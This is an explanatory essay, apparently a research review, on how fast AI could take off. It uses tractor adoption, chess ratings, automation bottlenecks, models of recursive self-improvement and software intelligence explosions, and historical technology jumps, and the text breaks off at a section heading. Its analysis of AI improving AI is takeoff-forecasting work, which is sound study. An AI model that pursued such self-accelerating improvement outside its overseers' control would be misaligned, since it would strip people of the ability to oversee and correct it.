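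The thresholds also moved. As tractors spread, horses and their feed became cheaper. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, which kept horses competitive for longer, above all in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, add the price of labour. Horses need more human work than tractors, so low wages favoured them. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. With wages and the improving quality of tractors included, their model reproduces the slow spread even though its farmers always switch immediately to the most profitable mix. On this account, tractors spread slowly because for many farmers they weren't yet cheaper than horses, rather than because farmers were slow to notice a better machine.

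The sudden change was in horse breeding. In the six important breeding states that Olmstead and Rhode examined, the number of licensed studs peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. They explain this with the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of rearing one. When the ratio falls below one, rearing a colt loses money. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new pulling power that farmers invested in, although they still supplied most of the existing power.

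So Jones's pattern holds for investment, which shifted to tractors in about a decade. Replacing the horses themselves took four decades, because farmers kept using healthy horses for years after it stopped being worthwhile to buy new ones. The average age of farm horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Such delays are common. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Grübler's study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn, which a farmer could try by buying a different bag of seed, took between 4 and 12.

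Software may be more like the seed. In 2024, Jones and other long-serving staff at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by his estimate, a thousandth of his cost. There was no herd to wear out first, because new employees who preferred Claude's answers could just ask Claude instead of Jones.

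This example covers one task at one company, which sells Claude. Jones gives no figures on whether Claude's answers were as good as his. Most of what Claude did was extra work, since the number of questions rose more than sevenfold. But the example does show that a switch can happen within months after AI reaches a threshold, when switching takes no money or effort.

### Chess by the numbers

Chess is a cleaner test, because players have ratings. In the Elo system, the gap d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

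E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same S-curve that Epoch AI and METR use for benchmarks and tasks. Jones says computer chess improved by 50 rating points a year for 40 years. The table applies that pace to a program that approaches and then passes a human player whose rating stays fixed.

| Time | Rating gap | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years before parity | −1,500 | 0.02% |
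| 20 years before | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 years after | +500 | 95% |

Jones is right that steady improvement can produce a sudden change in results. The program gains 500 points every decade, but its expected score rises by only about 0.3 percentage points in the decade that ends twenty years before parity, and by 62 in the decade centred on parity. A player who judged the program only by its results would see almost no change for a generation and then lose most of their advantage within ten years.

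Jones's figures overstate the speed of the change, though. He says that a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. An expected score of 90 percent requires a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years, a program that started at 10 percent would reach only 66 percent. Draws would make the required change even larger, because a player who wins 90 percent of games and draws some of the rest has a lead of more than 382 points.

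The starting date looks late as well. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program had a rating of 2,902 in 2006. Counting back at 50 points a year gives about 2,600 in 2000, above the 2,500 required for the grandmaster title. AI Impacts' ratings do support the steady pace. They imply an average gain of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, although the 1957 figure comes from a graph whose sources nobody has traced.

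### How wide is the human range?

A threshold is sharp only for one opponent, or for many opponents of similar strength. Human chess ratings range from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882. The threshold for each player was fairly narrow, but by AI Impacts' dates, programs took 49 years to go from matching beginners in 1957 to passing the best player in 2006.

Other games give similar results. Draughts programs took an estimated 38 years to cross the human range, ending in 1994 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). Go programs took more than 30 years (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). In StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). The exception is image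 classification, where computers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on a test called ImageNet (AI Impacts, 2020).

Five years earlier, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had argued more generally, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), that if AI crosses the human range slowly in one narrow skill after another, a general AI that combines many such skills should also take some time to go from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. But she also gave a reason why this might not hold. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation from the link between brain size and intelligence suggests that doubling a human brain would add about 300. An AI that scaled as brains seem to would cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

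A commenter on her essay raises what seems to me a more serious difficulty.

The gap between a beginner and a champion comes largely from practice, so it is weak evidence of how much ability varies among people with the same training. If that variation is narrow, AI could cross it quickly, even though AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the human range looks large compared with the range of ability below it, but this implies little about the pace of AI.

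Recent general-purpose models have crossed the range of human ability far faster than chess programs did, at least on tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places groups of people on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, treating each group as if it were an AI model. Average people score 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. The best AI models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and field experts in 2025. A straight line through the models' scores reaches the level of top performers in October 2027, so the whole crossing would take about five years.

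However, the human figures rest on little data, since most groups have only two to four test results. The researchers also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense on which people do well and AI has done poorly. With those included, average people scored above the experts. One reader objected that people at all these levels still have jobs. The five-year figure applies to closed technical questions, and the thresholds for other kinds of work may be much further apart.

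FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, shows how quickly AI can now go from failing most of a test to nearly solving it. In July 2025, when Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, the best AI scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

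In odds, that is a move from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour. The same change in odds between two chess players would correspond to about 1,150 Elo points, or 23 years of progress at Jones's rate. Here it took 14 months. If the logarithm of the odds rose evenly, the score went from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months. An even rise is enough to produce the whole increase, so the percentages alone can't show whether mathematical ability sped up or kept improving at a steady, fast pace through a set of problems of similar difficulty.

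### Clearing the last bottleneck

Suppose that a project takes one person 100 days, with each task following the last. A machine then learns to do some of the tasks instantly. If those tasks used to take a share f of the time, the project now takes 100 × (1 − f) days, and its speed has risen by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

Automating 50 percent of the work makes it twice as fast, 90 percent ten times as fast, and 99 percent a hundred times as fast. Most of the gains come at the end, since going from 98 to 99 percent doubles the speed, as automating the first 50 percent does.

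If automation advances by ten percentage points of the original work each year, the project runs twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In year ten the last task becomes instant, and the formula gives an infinite speed. The speed curve, 1/(1 − 0.1t), is the same as a feedback curve with a power of 2, although the example involves no machines improving themselves.

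The shape of takeoff depends on the pace of automation. If machines automate half of the remaining work each year, the speed doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If some tasks can never be automated, the speed levels off. The formula alone therefore doesn't make a late transition more likely. That depends on whether the last few percent of tasks are automated as quickly as the earlier ones.

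The result also depends on the machines being extremely fast. If machines do a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s). With machines ten times as fast as people, automating 99 percent of the work makes the project 9.2 times as fast, and automating the last percent raises this only to 10. Automating the last percent makes a large difference only if the machines are so fast that people's remaining share of the work takes up most of the time.

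The formula also assumes that nobody stands idle, so it fits a large organisation only if people whose work is automated move to the tasks that remain. On a production line with ten equally fast stages and a separate crew at each, automating nine stages adds nothing to output if the displaced crews can't help at the tenth. Output jumps only when the last stage is automated. Most real organisations probably fall somewhere between these cases. A laboratory, for example, can retrain a programmer to run experiments, but that takes time.

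### When one task can replace another

The formula assumes that every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Often people can do more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. A chemist with a fast simulator, for example, might run many more simulations and fewer experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is 0 if the proportions are fixed, and it rises as tasks become easier to exchange. If people can also move freely between tasks, the speed-up is

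(1 − f + f·s^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

When ε is 0, this is the earlier formula for machines of limited speed. As ε approaches 1, it becomes s^f. The table assumes machines that work a hundred times as fast as people.

| Share of work automated | Fixed proportions (ε = 0) | Some substitution (ε = 0.5) | Easier substitution (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| 99% | 50 | 84 | 95 |
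| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three columns end at the same value, but substitution makes the gains arrive earlier. Automating the final 1 percent doubles the speed with fixed proportions, but adds only 5 percent with an elasticity of 1. The argument for a sudden finish is therefore strongest for work that needs every step, and weak for work that people can rearrange.

Farmers changed a good deal to make use of tractors. In a 1916 survey in Illinois that Olmstead and Rhode cite, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. Others changed their crops or earned money by ploughing for neighbours. These changes let them profit from a machine that could do only part of the work. But they still needed horses to weed the corn, and many kept them until a tractor could do that too.

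Jones's job shows how a threshold in one task can limit progress on a larger one. He says that answering questions was a large part of his work. If it took half his time, losing 80 percent of the questions freed 40 percent of his hours, enough to do his remaining work about 1.7 times as fast. To replace him entirely, Claude would have to cross a threshold in each of his other tasks. If those thresholds are close together, Claude could take over most of his work within a year or two of the first task. If they are as far apart as the skill levels of a chess beginner and a champion, it could take decades.

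### How much warning would there be?

An approaching threshold is visible in the trend long before it is clear from the results. At 50 Elo points a year, anyone who plotted the ratings of chess programs could have seen parity coming decades ahead. Someone who waited for programs to score 10 percent against a given player would have had less than eight years left before parity. At the pace of progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, going from 10 to 50 percent would have taken less than five months.

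A trend gives early warning only if it measures the right thing and the forecaster knows where the threshold is. A graph of engine quality would not have shown that the farm horse's future depended on whether a tractor could weed corn. Breeders, whose income depended on demand for horses, anticipated the change better and cut back sharply while the farm herd was still near its peak. USDA officials noticed the fall in breeding in the mid-1920s but misread it, publishing an article titled "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight".

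Output can be a poor guide to how soon a bottleneck will clear. In the example where automation rises by ten percentage points a year, the project goes only twice as fast five years before full automation and 3.3 times as fast three years before. Output rises earlier and gives more warning where tasks can replace one another, but it gives no warning on the production line with fixed crews.

A list of the tasks that people still do is a better guide, if it is complete. Suppose a forecaster believes that machines do 99 percent of a project instantly, and so expects it to go a hundred times as fast. If the list leaves out a task that takes people another 1 percent of the original time, the project goes only fifty times as fast. The forecaster's date for full automation is also too early, by however long machines need to learn the missing task.

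## When does AI that improves AI cause an explosion?

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than a threshold or a bottleneck. AI has to speed up the research that produces better AI, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of that research. The usual model is the feedback equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is AI capability and p, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and A grows roughly with the square of time. If p is 2, each takes half as long as the last.

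Whenever p is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the earlier example with a power of 1.2. The equation gives no reason to expect one value of p over another, so economists start from assumptions about how research works.

### Jones's research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied:

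dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at once produce only 1.6 times as much. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same staff improves it at half the previous percentage rate. Percentage growth therefore keeps slowing if the staff is fixed, and steady growth needs ever more researchers.

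AI could supply them. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and H a fixed stock of computer chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = HA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δH^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δH^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) that this is the feedback equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down. Ord notes that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

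We can't measure λ and β in an AI that doesn't exist yet, but we can estimate their ratio from the history of human research. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio, called r, is the returns to software research. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

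Rearranging the formula for p gives p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. When r is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the software, which doubles the number of AI researchers. That is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. When r is not 1, p and r usually differ. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 2 but lowers p to 1.25.

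### How large is r?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this model to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. "Software" in the title means that the chips stay fixed while AI improves everything else, such as training methods, data and the programs around a model.

They illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in this model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each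 doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The table assumes that AI has just taken over all AI research, that software efficiency then doubles in the first month, and that λ is 1.

| r | p | Next four doublings, in days | Efficiency after a year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 61, 122, 243, 487 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 41, 55, 74, 100 | 46 |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4,096 |
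| 1.4 | 1.29 | 25, 20, 17, 14 | infinite by day 169 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 22, 15, 11, 8 | infinite by day 104 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 19, 12, 8, 5 | infinite by day 82 |

The outcome is extremely sensitive to r, and estimates of r are rough. Eth and Davidson rely most on an estimate from Epoch AI, which compared the efficiency of image-recognition software from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. The central estimate is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. An unpublished early analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

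Eth and Davidson then raise these figures. Developers also improve a model after its main training, which might double r, and AI gains new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure, which might double it again. Their best guess for recent AI research is therefore 1 to 4. Because hardware was growing throughout the period, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed chips. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 29 percent less time.

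Both adjustments are judgements, and either could move the answer across the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes a similar view of the evidence. Estimates in several fields put substantial probability on values above 1, but they rely on weak data and on models that probably omit something important.

An r above 1 also doesn't determine how far an explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and a co-author guess that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

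### Would the researchers run out of experiments?

AI research uses a great deal of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Much of the rest went to experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, those researchers could have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

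How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Suppose the two start out equally important. If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double the research effort, and the loop soon stalls. If it is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour, which halves the effective value of r from 1.4 to 0.7. If it is well above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce experiments, and the loop can continue.

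Forethought's main reply is that better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they halve the computing power needed for a training run, they can do twice as many runs. In the square-root case, labour and experiments then both double, so research effort doubles and r returns to 1.4. Abundant AI labour could also make each experiment more informative by catching bugs beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear.

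This reply fails if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, because a laboratory with fixed chips can run only a limited number of those, however efficient its software. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, which favours an explosion. But they conclude that if progress depends on experiments at the largest scale, a shortage of computing power could still hold it back. Their data on wages and research computing are patchy, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

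There is some evidence that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But predicting how a known design will scale is easier than finding a new one, and some good ideas may help only in large models. An analysis by Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

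In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason not to extrapolate too far from the pattern. Researchers expected to have larger computers each year, which may be why they found algorithms that suit large models. With fixed hardware, they would have a reason to look for a different kind of improvement.

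Training time is another obstacle, since the main training of a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, developers could cut each run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They could also improve prompts and tools, which requires no new training. The length of a training run is partly a choice, and developers would want shorter runs during rapid progress because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

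### How strong is the loop now?

Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors avoid some of these problems by measuring the whole loop at once. They study whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or chips. Cunningham and Whitfill introduced the work in a note for METR in July 2026, and the September version of the paper gives a rough figure.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, which gives an r of 1. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in its effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

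Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop has a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and even a correct figure for labour would overstate the gain in research, which also needs computing power. Both points make the loop weaker than 0.56. But the loop could also be stronger. Their paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and the loop is already above it. The gain per point may also have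 risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth about 17 percent.

So the finding that the loop is below the threshold may not hold, but the loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also expect it to strengthen, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also describe a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. The loops add up, so together they could pass the threshold even if the software loop alone did not.

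A loop above the threshold can still stall. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computing power to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Or suppose AI improves the code that runs on the chips, and the chips already reach half of their theoretical speed. Better code can then at most double their speed. In both cases progress accelerates for a while and then slows, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, so such spurts seem likely to me.

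### Growth faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the feedback equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from writing the feedback as a power of A. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

for which the solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date.

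In general, if dA/dt = f(A), a gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times shows that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite. The integral is finite when f(A) is A^1.01 but not when it is A log A. The A log A case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord concedes that this is a narrow case. A little duplicated effort, or slightly harder ideas, would be enough to rule it out.

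Ord's stronger argument is that developers improve AI in rounds, because they have to design, train and test a model before it can help to build its successor. He calls the length of a round the generation time. The feedback equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up the next.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting point, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. With yearly rounds, A is finite after any finite number of years, whatever the formula for the gain per round, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as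 a day.

Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's example is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and it needs two years to double their speed. The AI itself then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

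and at the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite.

Singular growth requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that their total length is finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, so that the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months, the total grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but singular growth never happens, even if A multiplies enormously in each round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is finite.

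Ord states as a theorem that growth in rounds is singular if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and their total gain is unlimited. Large gains can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the rounds shrink fast enough, a gain of one unit per round is enough, and so are shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. A model can revise the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but such changes probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. His default view is therefore that growth will be faster than exponential but not singular.

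This is a convincing objection to taking the infinity literally, but hardly anyone in this debate does. It has less force against an explosion in the ordinary sense. Suppose each round in Solomonoff's example takes at least one week. The model then follows the original almost exactly until just before the end of year 4, when computer speed has risen more than a hundredfold. After that, speed doubles every week. This is exponential growth, but it would multiply speed by 4.5 quadrillion in a year. Physical limits would stop it long before the year was over.

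Generation time matters more in the early rounds. In the table above, with an r of 3, software doubles five times in less than three months, and the last doubling takes five days. But if each doubling requires a new model that takes two months to train, five doublings take ten months. The pace then depends on how quickly developers can shorten the rounds or how much they can gain from each one. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

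In the sequence he finds plausible, growth is first exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. He also warns that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out singular growth. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent look like the start of a hyperbola, but if they keep rising by ten points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

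### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Most of his premises are easier to accept than this conclusion.

He starts from the claims that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. METR found good evidence for the second claim: software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and are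 less productive as a result. However, in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needs only the narrow skill of finding better algorithms, so software could explode while most of the economy changed little.

Naam's next premise is that impressive results hide sharply diminishing returns. An experiment by Cunningham and others supports him. They had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task people had already worked on for a long time. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. This is evidence against an explosion from simply running more copies of one model, but weaker evidence against the full loop, in which a better model takes over the search and may find improvements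 its predecessor missed.

He also sees no sign of acceleration so far. This argument was stronger in September than it is now, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously did in two (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Even a record without acceleration would be limited evidence against a later explosion, because growth driven by feedback looks almost exactly exponential at first.

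Three more of Naam's premises are that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. All three are probably true, but they are compatible with an explosion. In Jones's equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the explosive rows of the table already account for this. AI researchers would also supply exponentially growing effort if their number rose with the efficiency of their software. The premises support Naam only if β is larger than λ, so his argument depends on the measured strength of the loop.

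Naam relies here on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figure implies that the loop needs to be about 1.8 times stronger for an explosion. With their other inputs unchanged, Naam's shortfall of five to ten times would mean that 16 points of AI progress had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. That is quite possible, since a programmer who writes code four times as fast doesn't do research four times as fast. But the size of the shortfall then depends on how much AI progress raises research productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about that.

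Naam finds further support in data from OpenAI, but such data is hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers. But it also means that research inputs are growing faster, and if progress hasn't sped up in proportion, the return on those inputs is lower than the older estimates imply.

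Naam admits that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, was agnostic about its conclusion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he later doubted that discussions of AI safety should centre on this question. An argument in Ord's paper supports the same doubt. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed at ten, the shape of the curve wouldn't change, but the world would get a decade of progress every year.

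### Which values give which shape?

Growth with r just above 1 would be hard to tell from steady growth in practice, even though it is mathematically an explosion. The table shows how much software efficiency has to rise before its percentage growth rate is ten times higher or lower than at the start, assuming fixed chips and no duplicated effort.

| r | Change in the growth rate | Rise in efficiency by then |
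|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ten times slower | 10-fold |
| 0.7 | ten times slower | 215-fold |
| 0.9 | ten times slower | a billion-fold |
| 1 | none | – |
| 1.1 | ten times faster | 100 billion-fold |
| 1.4 | ten times faster | 3,200-fold |
| 2 | ten times faster | 100-fold |
| 3 | ten times faster | 32-fold |

A late transition therefore needs an r that stays well above 1 even after allowing for scarce experiments, and enough room for improvement before AI reaches a ceiling. If the best possible software is a thousand times as efficient as the first AI that can do all AI research, an r of 3 could speed up growth a hundredfold on the way to that ceiling. An r of 1.4 could speed it up about sevenfold, and an r of 1.1 less than twofold. These figures are upper limits because r would fall as AI approached the ceiling. The rounds must also become short enough to allow the faster growth.

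Growth stays close to exponential if r is between about 0.9 and 1.1. It also stays exponential if the loop is below the threshold while people keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate. In that case, a loop of constant strength s multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.56, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, but it wouldn't keep accelerating. If staff and chips grew more slowly than before, the feedback might only maintain the old exponential growth rate, as Naam suspects.

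If r is lower and chips are fixed, the boost AI gives research fades. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Suppose it falls to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and after a little over 14 months the doubling time is back to six months. By then software is about 65 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken three years at the old pace. If r is 0.5, the boost ends after five months and the gain is only sixfold.

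## Do technologies jump off their trends, and would AI?

A sudden takeoff could also come from a single advance that puts AI far above its old trend, as nuclear fission did for explosives. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected cases of such jumps in other technologies to learn how common they are and where they happen.

### How to measure a jump

For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends, from building heights to syphilis deaths. They found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each trend, they gathered past records, decided whether earlier progress was linear or exponential, and compared every new record with that trend.

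Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is worth 100 years of progress at that rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They called it robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be an unmistakable departure from it.

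| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 large, robust jumps: an Egyptian pyramid, a steamship, two telegraph cables, a bridge, a flight, a long-range gun, a missile, a superconductor and the atomic bomb.

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but this probably overstates the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. The researchers were looking for jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) warned that the sample was probably heavily skewed towards large ones. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere went through 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had shown a big discontinuity. If a third of those count as large and robust, the figure drops to 8 percent. One objection to his list is that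 it includes cases where a new product, such as petroleum, replaced an old one, even if the heating or transport it was used for improved smoothly.

These percentages cover a technology's whole history, but a forecast about AI needs a rate. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of an average trend, which implies a 3 percent chance of one in thirty years. The rate per new record was 1.4 percent, which implies a 34 percent chance in thirty records. AI developers can set thirty records in a few years. The rate per record is probably too high for AI, because records that come in quick succession tend to be small steps. But the rate per year is probably too low, because it includes centuries in which hardly anyone was trying to improve the technology.

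### Four jumps

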